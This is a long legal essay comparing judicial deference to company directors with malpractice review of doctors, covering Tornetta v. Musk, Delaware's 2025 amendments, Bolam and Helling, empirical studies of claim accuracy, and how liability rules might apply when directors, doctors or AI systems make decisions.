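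One argument against the usual explanation of the business judgment rule, that judges know too little about business, is that judges are not surgeons either, yet courts review surgeons' decisions. The Michigan Supreme Court said in *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) that judges are not business experts, and courts have repeated the point since. Hindsight bias doesn't explain the difference either, since a bad outcome can distort the view of an operation as easily as that of a merger. But shareholders can vote directors out or sell their shares, while a patient has no similar options, so a lawsuit may be her only remedy.

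Goshen and Stein say that specialized courts could try mismanagement claims much like other malpractice claims if they had to, but do not claim that those courts would do it well. They expect judges to make more mistakes than shareholders, so their theory still relies on the limits of what a court can find out. It adds the condition that deference makes sense only if somebody else can hold the decision-maker to account more accurately or at lower cost.

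Critics can reasonably doubt that shareholders meet this condition. Someone who owns a few hundred shares has little reason to spend weeks investigating a failed project. Large investment funds own enough to care, but Goshen and Stein acknowledge that it is disputed whether fund managers, who invest other people's money, have enough reason to act. If a court dismisses a lawsuit early, shareholders may also not get the documents they need to decide whether to replace the board. Even if they do replace it, removing people from their jobs does not compensate anyone for the loss. In 1974, the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by letting managers abuse shareholders.

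The legal scholar Holger Spamann offers a simpler defence of the rule, which Goshen and Stein also discuss. He argues that lawsuits about business decisions are expensive and courts decide some of them wrongly, while the lawsuits probably improve managers' behaviour only a little. His argument doesn't assume that shareholders supervise well, but it depends on estimates of costs and benefits. The director-liability counts cannot provide these because they show only who paid, not how anyone managed.

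### Tornetta v. Musk and the 2025 amendments

The suit over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla was hard to decide, even though a conflict of interest is supposed to make a case easy for a court. In 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk, the chief executive, options to buy 1 percent of the company's shares each time Tesla reached a new pair of targets, one for market value and one for revenue or earnings. The last of the twelve steps required a market value of $650 billion. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73 percent of the votes cast, and Tesla went on to meet every target. Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, described the award, worth nearly $56 billion, as the largest in the history of public markets.

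Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued. Musk held only 21.9 percent of the votes, but after a five-day trial the court found that he had controlled this transaction. He had set the pace, nobody had seriously bargained with him over the size of the award, and the board had not compared it with pay at similar companies. The court also found that the shareholders' vote did not count in the directors' favour, because the company had not told them about the directors' ties to Musk or the flaws in the process. Under entire fairness the directors had to prove the plan fair. They failed, and the court cancelled the plan in January 2024. Shareholders voted for it again that June, after being given the court's opinion, but the court refused to change its decision.

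The Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal in December 2025, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors were liable, so they reversed the remedy without deciding that question. Cancelling a contract requires the court to put both sides back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The trial court had said it could not cancel only the unfair part, because the defendants had not shown what a fair award would have been. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shareholder had to prove the right remedy. It restored the whole plan and awarded nominal damages of $1, as Bell, Kristy and Grasso report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*. The shareholder's lawyers lost a $345 million fee and received four times their usual rates instead.

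Both parts of this supposedly easy task were hard here. Two courts spent seven years on the case without settling whether Musk, who held about a fifth of Tesla's votes, controlled the board. Judging the price was even harder. A court can compare a contract for steel with other contracts for steel, but the directors argued that no company was comparable to Tesla. The trial judge disagreed, but she could not determine how much pay would have been fair for Musk.

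Delaware's legislature had meanwhile changed the rules with its 2025 amendments, which Goshen and Stein call the most sweeping in fifty years. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and real managerial power. Musk's 21.9 percent would not be enough. The amendments also exempt most deals with a controlling shareholder from entire fairness review if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the disinterested votes approves them. A year earlier, the state's Supreme Court had required both, and a buyout of the other shareholders still does.

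A fixed threshold makes the court's work easier and the result more predictable. But a powerful founder then knows exactly how many shares he can hold without facing the stricter test. Whether the benefits outweigh this drawback depends on how often people with less than a third of the votes control boards.

### Directors who rely on AI

If a board bought a company because an AI system recommended it, and no director could explain why, Delaware's business judgment rule would probably still protect the directors. The rule requires them to inform themselves of the material information reasonably available, and if nobody can extract the system's reasons, those reasons are not available. In *Van Gorkom*, the court faulted the directors for accepting a price without asking where it came from. A board could avoid that mistake by asking how the system had performed on earlier acquisitions, what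 data it had used, whether its supplier stood to gain from the purchase, and how many times management had run it before it gave this answer. A judge who understood the system no better than the directors could still check whether they had asked these questions.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute calls such an expert a "person", so this protection does not easily cover software. A report that the finance chief wrote with the system's help qualifies more easily, even if he cannot explain the recommendation either. The protection might then depend on whether somebody signed the output.

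Directors who asked no questions might lose the business judgment rule's presumption, but with an exculpation clause they would still owe no damages for carelessness. They would face a greater risk of liability if they knew the system was unreliable and used it anyway, or if they let it run something as important as food safety at an ice-cream company without arranging to hear about its failures. German law also has a business judgment rule but is less forgiving on paper. If the company sues a director, he must prove that he acted with proper care, so he would have to persuade the court that an unexplained recommendation was adequate information.

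It is harder to say whether the protection would still be justified. Goshen and Stein trust shareholders to learn over time whether a manager is unlucky, lazy or incompetent. Shareholders could follow an AI system's results in the same way, and replacing it would be easier than replacing a chief executive. But if the company switches to a new version every few months, the old version's record may be little help in predicting how the next will perform. Firing the directors also does not improve the system.

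Conflicts of interest would also be harder to find. When a director owns a supplier, the contract and the share register show it. But if the chief executive's bonus grew with the size of the company, and his staff had adjusted the system until it favoured acquisitions, the board might approve one deal after another in good faith, and the shareholders' lawyers might find no conflict in the contracts.

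## How professions set the standard by which they are judged

In a malpractice suit, the court judges the merits of the surgeon's decision, which it would refuse to do for a company director. But courts have traditionally measured that decision against professional custom, meaning what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. Jurors therefore have to find out how spinal surgeons usually perform an operation and whether the defendant did the same, without having to work out for themselves how to perform it.

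### Custom in ordinary negligence and in medicine

In most negligence cases, custom is only evidence of due care. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two coal barges sank in a gale while under tow. With working radios, the tugs would have received a storm warning, but the only sets on board belonged to the crews and did not work. Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. A radio cost little and was fairly reliable, and he thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices. He could compare the price of a radio with the loss of a barge without knowing much about seamanship.

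American doctors started the twentieth century under the same rule. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes how they gained the privilege of setting their own standard as their social status rose. Courts and scholars justified the privilege mainly by arguing that lay jurors cannot judge medicine and that doctors can be trusted to put patients before profit. In a 1985 suit against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court used the second argument to explain why doctors may set their own standard and car engineers may not. In a 2017 Wisconsin case that Peters cites, customary care did not even have to be scientifically tested or proven effective.

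### What the jury hears about custom

Jurors learn the custom from expert witnesses in the defendant's profession, who often don't know it themselves. Peters points out that these witnesses can rarely say what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and that one physician-lawyer thought finding out would take a national survey. Some patients are so unusual that no prevailing practice exists for them. Many courts therefore let experts testify that the care was "acceptable" or "appropriate", which is closer to the experts' own opinion of good medicine than to a report of what doctors do.

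Sometimes the profession is divided. If half of surgeons operate on a certain injury immediately and the other half wait, neither group departs from custom. Under the American "two schools of thought" doctrine, a doctor may follow either. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992) that a school needs the support of a considerable number of respected professionals in the field, and that the doctor must prove that support. A federal court applying Pennsylvania law in 1953 had gone further. It approved the dismissal of a case because the experts disagreed about the best treatment, and it did not want jurors to settle a question that divided doctors.

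The doctrine does not help when the experts disagree about whether a second school of thought exists, or about what the defendant did, and the jury has to choose which expert to believe. Peters reads the research on verdicts as showing that jurors who feel unable to choose find for the doctor.

### Bolam, Bolitho and Montgomery

English law explicitly protected doctors who followed minority schools of medical opinion. John Bolam broke his hips in 1954 during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant or restraints. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. In *Maynard* (1984), the House of Lords added that a judge may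 not find negligence merely because he prefers a competing body of medical opinion.

In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords limited deference to experts by holding that their opinion must have a logical basis. A judge may therefore ask whether the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. But the Law Lords expected judges to reject a body of competent medical opinion only rarely, and the family of the brain-damaged boy in the case lost their claim.

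In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using the profession's standard for warnings about risk. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would. How much risk to accept depends on what the patient values, and doctors have no special expertise in that. But the court held in *McCulloch* (2023) that doctors need only discuss the treatments they consider reasonable, and that the Bolam test applies to that choice.

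### American courts and the retreat from custom

The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further than any of these English decisions. Barbara Helling had lost most of her sight to glaucoma by the age of 32. A pressure test could have revealed the disease years earlier, but experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because at most about one in 25,000 of them had it. The jury found for her doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict and declared them negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap.

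An eye-pressure test seems comparable to a tugboat's radio, because a judge can understand what each does and costs. If the disease affects one young patient in 25,000, doctors have to test about 25,000 of them to find a case. At a hypothetical $10 a test, that comes to $250,000, before any follow-up tests on healthy patients with high readings. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that much, but the court in *Helling* considered only the cost of testing one patient. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call these doctors unreasonable. He would have preferred to hold them liable without finding fault. Washington's legislature responded with a statute on the standard of care, but in *Gates v. Jensen* the court held that the statute had not overturned *Helling*.

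Peters argues that judging doctors by custom leaves early adopters of a well-supported new treatment open to liability, and protects doctors who keep to an obsolete one as long as enough colleagues do too. Medical practice can be slow to change. Fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Peters also doubts that doctors can be trusted to ignore money, since those who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order its tests far more often.

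In 2000, he counted twelve American jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine others that had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, together roughly 40 percent of the states. He considers an exact count nearly impossible because many courts use conflicting language, but cites a 2023 memorandum that found similar wording in most states' model jury instructions.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements of the law that courts often follow but do not have to. It approved one on medical malpractice on May 21, 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). Under it, doctors must provide the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*,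 a summary for doctors, explains that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard, but the drafters removed the presumption after strong objections, mostly from the patients' side.

Peters, who advised the drafters, supports the change but considers it less radical than it sounds. Patients still need a doctor to testify for them. Jurors may reject what doctors usually do, but they may not substitute their own idea of competence for the profession's. Helling might therefore still lose under the restatement, because even her own experts testified that the profession's standards did not require the test.

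### Whether doctors respond to the standard

Many American states once followed a locality rule, which judged doctors by the customs of their own area. States replaced this rule with a national standard at different times, and Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used those differences in timing to study the effect of the change. The gap between state and national rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures shrank by 30 to 50 percent. For example, if a state had performed a procedure on 20 of every 100 patients and the national figure was 30, the state's figure would rise to between 23 and 25.

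The locality rule had also required patients who sued to find a local expert, and Frakes mentions the difficulty of finding doctors willing to testify against their peers. Some of the effect could therefore come from a greater risk of losing in court rather than from the new standard. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found a similar convergence in surgery rates at county level, stronger in rural counties. Doctors seem to adjust their work to the legal standard even though insurers pay most of the awards.

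Treatment closer to the national average is not necessarily better. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs in hospital records that quality improved where the new rule set a higher clinical standard. But a national custom can also delay the adoption of new treatments. Mushinski and Zahran studied vaginal births after an earlier caesarean, using American birth records from 1990 to 2002. They found that doctors under a national standard were slower to adopt an innovation before it became standard practice, and quicker afterwards (summarised in Healthcare Economist, *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?*, 2026).

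### When a doctor disagrees with an AI system

If doctors follow whatever standard they expect a court to apply, it matters how jurors react to a doctor who overrules an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. Participants read about a doctor treating a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor followed or rejected that advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

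| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommendation | American adults | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Americans rated either dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI system had recommended it. Among German adults, the AI system's recommendation clearly raised the rating of only the standard dose. The German doctors, who stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint, were more lenient overall. Like the Americans, they rated the unusual dose higher when the AI system had recommended it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not stop doctors from using AI. However, the experiment used only one scenario, and people who give a doctor 4.7 out of 7 might still find for her in court.

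Experiments in radiology found larger effects on the judgment of fault itself. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test with more than 1,300 laypeople. In one case, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. With no mention of AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. That fell to half if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three quarters if the system had found it. Where both had missed it, telling participants how often the system's negative results were wrong lowered support for the patient from half to a third.

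Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI system always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 53 percent if he had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI and order unnecessary follow-up tests.

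Doctors may face claims for ignoring a good AI system as well as for trusting a bad one. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended.

### Whether custom could work for AI systems

Custom is useful evidence for a court because many practitioners have arrived at it separately. If a method regularly harmed patients, some surgeons would probably notice and stop using it. A thousand copies of one AI model do not provide this check, because they are likely to share the same mistake. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* compared three AI models with an expert panel on nine invented malpractice cases, running each model five times per case. In a case about an amoxicillin allergy, the panel found a treatment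 mistake, but Gemini found no fault in any of its five runs. A court that treated those runs as five witnesses would have heard a unanimous wrong answer. In another case, all fifteen runs missed a fault that the panel had found, so models from different companies may not be independent either. Nine cases are too few to show how often this happens.

AI could also weaken custom among doctors. If most hospitals buy the same system and doctors are afraid to overrule it, its recommendations will become the custom by which courts judge doctors.

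A court could instead treat the companies that develop AI as the peers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers could defend themselves under *Bolam* by following an accepted industry standard, as long as it stands up to logical scrutiny. But a few competing companies would then set the standard for themselves, and on the Arizona court's reasoning they have more in common with Volkswagen's engineers than with doctors. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies *The T.J. Hooper* to AI developers and argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments must act on them. This should work when a company has ignored a plain warning in its own log, but it is less helpful when the court has to decide how much more testing a careful company would have done.

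Practice also has to stay the same long enough for experts to describe it. A surgeon can testify about how colleagues operated four years ago because she was operating then too. If developers replace a model every few months, there may never be a settled way of using it, and by the time of the trial the experts may be describing a product nobody uses any more.

Judging professionals by custom also requires someone who can recognise a departure from it and understand what it means. Another surgeon can often see from the operative notes where a colleague did something unusual. An AI agent's logs may record every step, but if the agent is more capable than the expert reading them, the expert may be unable to tell whether an unusual step was a mistake or a better decision than the expert would have made.

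*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) would judge AI behaviour by what a reasonable person would have done, and would not excuse a model for being known to behave erratically. This would give jurors a familiar minimum to apply, but it may be too low. Suppose radiologists miss five bleeds in a hundred and an AI system misses two, and its maker knew of a cheap fix that would have cut this to one. The maker was careless even though the system did better than radiologists customarily do. American law expects people with superior skills to use them, but to apply that rule here, a court would need to know what the system could have achieved, which the practice of human radiologists doesn't show.

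Judging AI systems by what human professionals do can also discourage better decisions. An AI system might choose an unusual dose for a sound reason that no doctor has discovered. If the patient dies anyway, the departure from usual medical practice counts against the choice. A developer worried about such cases could train the system to prescribe what most doctors prescribe, even when it could do better.

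## How accurately malpractice litigation separates negligent from careful treatment

Researchers have measured the accuracy of malpractice litigation by asking doctors with no stake in the dispute to review the treatment, then comparing their opinions with the outcome of the claim. In the American studies, most patients whose claims these doctors support receive a payment, and most of the others do not. But few patients injured by negligence make a claim, so litigation puts much less pressure on doctors and hospitals than the payment rates alone suggest.

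### What happened to 1,452 claims

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The claims concerned surgery, childbirth, medication and missed or late diagnoses, and 80 percent involved significant disability or death. A doctor trained in the relevant field spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file, judging whether medical care had injured the patient and, if so, whether the cause was an error. Nobody checked the doctor's opinion in nine out of ten files. The files showed how each claim had ended, but the researchers told the doctors to ignore this.

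Reviewers found an error in 889 claims and none in 515. Patients received a payment in 73 percent of the claims with an error and 28 percent of those without one. Another 37 claims involved no injury, and six of those led to a payment. Overall, the outcome matched the reviewer's opinion in 73 percent of claims. Claims with an error but no payment (16 percent) were more common than claims with a payment but no error (about 10 percent). Payment is only a rough stand-in for a finding of liability, because most of the claims never reached a verdict.

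Reviewers also recorded how confident they were, on a scale of one to six.

| Evidence that an error caused the harm | Claims paid |
|---|---|
| Little or none | 19% |
| Slight to modest | 32% |
| Close call, error less likely than not | 52% |
| Close call, error more likely than not | 61% |
| Moderate to strong | 72% |
| Virtually certain | 84% |

The payment rate in this table rises gradually, and by only nine points at the dividing line in the middle, where the burden of proof in a civil case would suggest a jump from almost no payments to almost certain payment. Settlements explain part of this, since a patient with an even chance of winning can sensibly accept a reduced sum. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007), which analyzed the same claims, found that close calls were significantly more likely to end wrongly in both directions.

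Reviewers found an error in 653 of the 804 paid claims they could assess, or 81 percent, so a payment was a fairly good sign that something had gone wrong. Nonpayment was a much weaker sign of proper care, because reviewers also found errors in 37 percent of the unpaid claims.

Paid claims also brought patients more when there had been an error, an average of $521,560 compared with $313,205. Multiplying these averages by the payment rates gives an expected payment of about $383,000 for a claim with an error and $88,000 for one without, a difference of about $295,000.

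Payment was unusually common in this sample, at 56 percent of all claims. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, found that 27.8 percent of some 110,000 claims by adult patients in a national database were paid. About one in five of another national insurer's claims from 1991 to 2005 were paid, according to ABA Journal's *Most Physicians Will Be Sued for Medical Malpractice, Though Payouts Are Few*. Neither rate is higher than the one Studdert and colleagues found for claims without an error. Unless the databases count claims differently, patients with good claims probably do worse elsewhere than they did in this sample.

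### What juries add

Plaintiffs won 43 percent of the trials in which the reviewer had found an error and 9 percent of those in which the reviewer had not. The reviewer had found an error in 52 of the 158 trials that the defence won. Studdert and Mello found that going to trial was the strongest predictor that a claim involving such an error would fail.

These percentages do not show how jurors would decide an ordinary claim, because only 15 percent of claims ended in a verdict and the two sides had presumably settled many of the clearer ones. Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to go to trial as claims with one, perhaps because insurers refused to pay on them.

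Peters's review of three decades of research, *Doctors & Juries*, also found that trial outcomes favour doctors. According to a summary in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, patients won about half of the trials in which reviewing doctors thought the evidence of negligence was strong, 20 to 30 percent of the unclear ones and 10 to 20 percent of the weak ones. He concludes that jurors sympathise more with doctors than with the patients who sue them, and that defendants and their experts are better than patients and their experts at winning verdicts that go against the reviewers' opinion. The burden of proof also favours doctors.

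It is not clear that judges would decide malpractice cases more accurately than juries. Neil Vidmar, a law professor who studies juries, told a Senate committee about experiments in which judges privately decided civil cases while the jury was still deliberating (Vidmar 2006). The judges mostly agreed with the jurors, but the experiments did not focus on malpractice. More recently, Wong and colleagues counted 515 emergency and urgent-care trials and found that defendants won 92.6 percent of them, but nobody rated the merits of those cases.

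### The cost in time and money

In the sample of 1,452 claims, an average of five years passed between the injury and the end of the claim. A third took six years or more.

The insurers spent about $376 million on compensation and $73 million on defence. If the patients' lawyers took the usual 35 percent, they received $132 million of the compensation. Legal costs on both sides therefore came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation, and patients kept about $245 million of the $449 million the insurers spent.

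Claims involving an error accounted for 78 percent of the legal costs, although critics of malpractice law often blame such costs on baseless claims. Studdert and colleagues calculate that removing every claim without an error would have saved at most 16 percent of total spending. Claims that patients dropped or judges dismissed were still expensive to defend, at an average of $25,996 each in the emergency-care data.

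### Whether negligence or disability decides who gets paid

In 1996 Troyen Brennan, Colin Sox and Helen Burstin published a much less favourable result. They followed up claims from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of New York hospital records from 1984. The patient's disability predicted whether a claim led to payment, but the doctor's negligence did not. They suggested that deciding fault might be "an expensive sideshow", and critics of malpractice law have relied on their study ever since.

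In *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, Peters (2007) calls the finding an aberration. The study that produced it covered only 46 closed claims, few of which involved negligence. When two reviewers disagreed about whether the doctor had been negligent, the researchers counted the case as not negligent. They also used only two categories, so they had to group every doubtful claim with either the strong claims or the weak ones.

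A hypothetical example illustrates the last objection. Suppose defendants pay on 15 percent of weak claims, 50 percent of doubtful ones and 90 percent of strong ones, and that the three groups are the same size. If reviewers have only two categories and split the doubtful claims equally between them, the apparent payment rates become 27 percent for weak claims and 77 percent for strong ones. This shrinks the gap from 75 points to 50 but does not eliminate it, so the small number of claims they studied better explains why Brennan and his colleagues found no relationship at all.

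The payment rates in this example are close to those in the research. Peters reports that across more than a dozen studies, patients received a payment in 10 to 20 percent of weak claims, 40 to 65 percent of doubtful ones and 85 to 90 percent of strong ones. The largest study covered 8,231 claims against New Jersey doctors, and its payment rates were 21, 59 and 91 percent, according to Peters's *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements*. But doctors advising the insurer rated those claims early on, and the insurer presumably used the ratings to decide whether to settle. That would tie payments to the ratings even if the ratings were wrong. Studdert and colleagues avoided this problem by rating the claims afterwards, but their reviewers could see who had been paid.

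Even where payments follow the merits, Peters thinks patients receive too little. For example, a fair settlement for a doubtful claim with damages of $400,000 and an even chance of success would be $200,000. If half the patients with such claims settle for that amount and the other half give up, the average payment across all of them is $100,000. He attributes the shortfall to the defence's bargaining power. Insurers can afford to risk a trial, have more experienced lawyers and better information, and find it easier to get doctors to testify.

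A small study of neurologists had similar results. Cranberg, Glick and Sato (2007), in *Do the Claims Hold Up?*, examined all 42 claims that one insurer had closed over 20 years. The neurologist paid in one of the 23 claims without harmful negligence, but paid nothing in 13 of the 19 claims that involved it. Some of those 13 patients may have received money from a hospital or another doctor, which the study did not count.

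### Most injured patients never claim

All these percentages describe patients who made a claim. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) estimated that negligence injured about 1 percent of hospital patients in New York. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the hospital records with malpractice claims from across the state. Eight of the 280 patients injured by negligence had made a claim. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence made a claim.

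They also estimated that the state had 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim. Most of the claims in the sample came from patients the reviewers did not think had been injured by negligence, so the ratio does not support Vidmar's statement to the senators that one in seven injured patients sues.

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, also compared malpractice claims with hospital records, using 14,700 records from 1992. They estimated that 2.5 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim, or 3.8 percent of those that caused significant or major disability. Of the 18 claims they matched to the records, reviewers found no negligence in 14 and no injury from medical care in 10.

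Patients who sue without having suffered negligence may be acting in good faith. Farber and White (1990), in *Medical Malpractice*, analysed 252 cases against one hospital and concluded that patients often sue to find out what happened. If the records suggest negligence, the hospital settles; otherwise, the patient drops the case. Only 13 of the cases ended in a verdict, all for the defence.

Who claims also depends on what a lawyer can earn. In Colorado, negligently injured patients who made no claim were 60 on average, while those who claimed were 41. The patients who made no claim were also poorer and usually less badly hurt. Lost earnings make up much of a typical award, so a lawyer who works for a share of it has little reason to represent a retired patient. Vidmar cites research in which such lawyers turned down as many as nine cases in ten. He also describes a study of 220 births in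 Florida that ended in the child's death or permanent injury. Only 23 of the mothers sought legal advice, and none sued, although it is unclear from these figures how many of the 220 had a good case.

The two lines of research give different estimates of how many claims have merit. Reviewers found negligence in 22 percent of the Utah and Colorado claims, but an error in 63 percent of the injury claims from the five insurers. The Utah and Colorado reviewers had only the hospital record, while the later reviewers could read everything the insurer had collected and were looking for errors, a broader category than negligence. The Utah and Colorado sample, at 18 claims, is also too small for a precise estimate. If only 22 percent of claims had merit and the payment rates stayed at 73 and 28 percent, about 43 percent of paid claims would involve negligence, rather than 81 percent.

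### How much of the incentive is left

In the deterrence formula, the incentive to take care is the sanction multiplied by how much care reduces the chance of liability. These studies allow a rough estimate of the expected payment for a serious negligent injury. If 3.8 percent of such injuries lead to a claim, and the defence pays an average of $383,000 per claim involving an error, the expected payment is about $14,600 per injury. That is less than 3 percent of the $521,560 that a patient with a successful claim of this kind receives. Adding the defence's legal costs brings the expected total to about $16,500.

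Carelessness often harms nobody, which weakens the incentive further. Suppose one careless operation in ten causes a serious injury. The expected payment per careless operation is then about $1,500. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits would not spend $2,000 to make the operation safe. But if the average payment reflects the harm to the patient, that $2,000 would prevent about $52,000 of harm on average.

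More accurate courts would not raise the expected cost of a serious negligent injury by much. If every patient with an error claim received the average payment, that cost would rise from $14,600 to $19,800. If courts stayed as they are but twice as many injured patients claimed, it would rise to $29,100. Greater accuracy might also lead more patients to claim, if they expected to win. All of these figures are only rough estimates, because they combine data from different states and decades, and the filing rate for Utah and Colorado rests on only four claims.

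In *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, Mello and Hemenway (2004) compare malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if hardly anyone tested has the disease. They calculate that a patient is more than 20 times as likely to file a claim after a negligent injury as without one. But most claims still come from patients without a negligent injury, because there are so many more of them.

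At the Utah and Colorado rates, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year negligently injures about 100 of them, and two or three of those make a claim. Another nine or ten claims come from the other 9,900 patients. If the hospital halves its negligent injuries, its claims fall only from about 12 to 11 a year. Its payments fall further, by roughly a quarter if the insurers' payment rates apply, because claims with an error cost much more. Accurate courts therefore help a hospital that improves, but its managers might have trouble noticing the improvement in a single year's claims.

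Farber and White concluded that liability gives hospitals a real incentive to avoid negligence, because negligent care led to more and larger payments. But they did not measure whether the hospital they studied became more careful, and their cases leave out patients who never filed a claim.

Evidence on whether malpractice law changes how doctors practise is mixed. Frakes found that doctors moved towards a national standard of care when the law adopted one. In surveys, most doctors in high-risk specialties say that fear of lawsuits affects their decisions. But Wong and colleagues cite research in Texas, Georgia and South Carolina that found no change in emergency doctors' use of scans or hospital admissions after legal reforms meant to protect them. They also cite a comparison in which emergency doctors who had recently been sued worked much like colleagues who had not. These results concern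 how many tests and admissions doctors order, which may be a poor guide to how often they are negligent.

Malpractice payments do at least help predict future claims. Relias Media's *MDs Likely to Pay Malpractice Penalties Have Distinct Characteristics* reports that in a study of 66,426 payments between 2005 and 2014, a doctor's claims history was the most important predictor of further claims. A hospital or licensing board could use that history to decide which doctors to supervise more closely, even if the payments deterred nobody.

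### Why these measurements depend on other doctors

A court can only look as accurate as the reviewers who check it. In the study of 1,452 claims, a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files without knowing the first doctor's opinion. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

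A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Two reviewers who each labeled a random 63 percent of claims as errors would agree on about 53 percent of claims. At that rate of chance agreement, the overall kappa of 0.63 corresponds to agreement on about 83 percent of claims, the surgery kappa of 0.80 to about 91 percent, and the diagnosis kappa of 0.42 to about 73 percent.

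Disagreement among reviewers makes courts look less accurate than they are. If reviewers make mistakes independently, 83 percent agreement implies that each is wrong about one claim in ten. A court that never erred would still appear to be wrong in a tenth of cases overall and in about a sixth of diagnosis cases. Peters notes that experts in many fields disagree this often. Scientists reviewing each other's work disagree about 25 percent of the time, and doctors diagnosing physical illness disagree 23 to 34 percent of the time.

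Reviewers may also be systematically biased. Those who knew that a patient had been paid may have been more likely to find an error, which would make the system look more accurate than it was. But doctors also seem reluctant to condemn colleagues. Peters reports that when researchers described treatment that a panel of senior doctors had judged clearly negligent, only 30 percent of the doctors they asked thought the patient should be compensated. Some payments that reviewers considered wrong may therefore have been justified.

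An error is not necessarily negligent. Studdert and colleagues defined an error as a plan that was wrong for its purpose or a failure to carry out a plan as intended. A slip of a surgeon's hand may meet that definition even if she took all the care the law requires. So may a doctor's choice of a poor treatment that most colleagues would also have chosen, although a court that follows professional custom should find for him. Some patients whose claims involved errors but failed may therefore have had no legal right to compensation. The researchers acknowledge the distinction between error and negligence, but add that even experts in law and medicine struggle to explain it.

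Despite their faults, the reviewers were competent to judge the treatment. A more capable AI agent might have no reviewers qualified to judge its work. If reviewers' ratings were no better than guesses, payments would appear unrelated to merit even if courts decided every case correctly.

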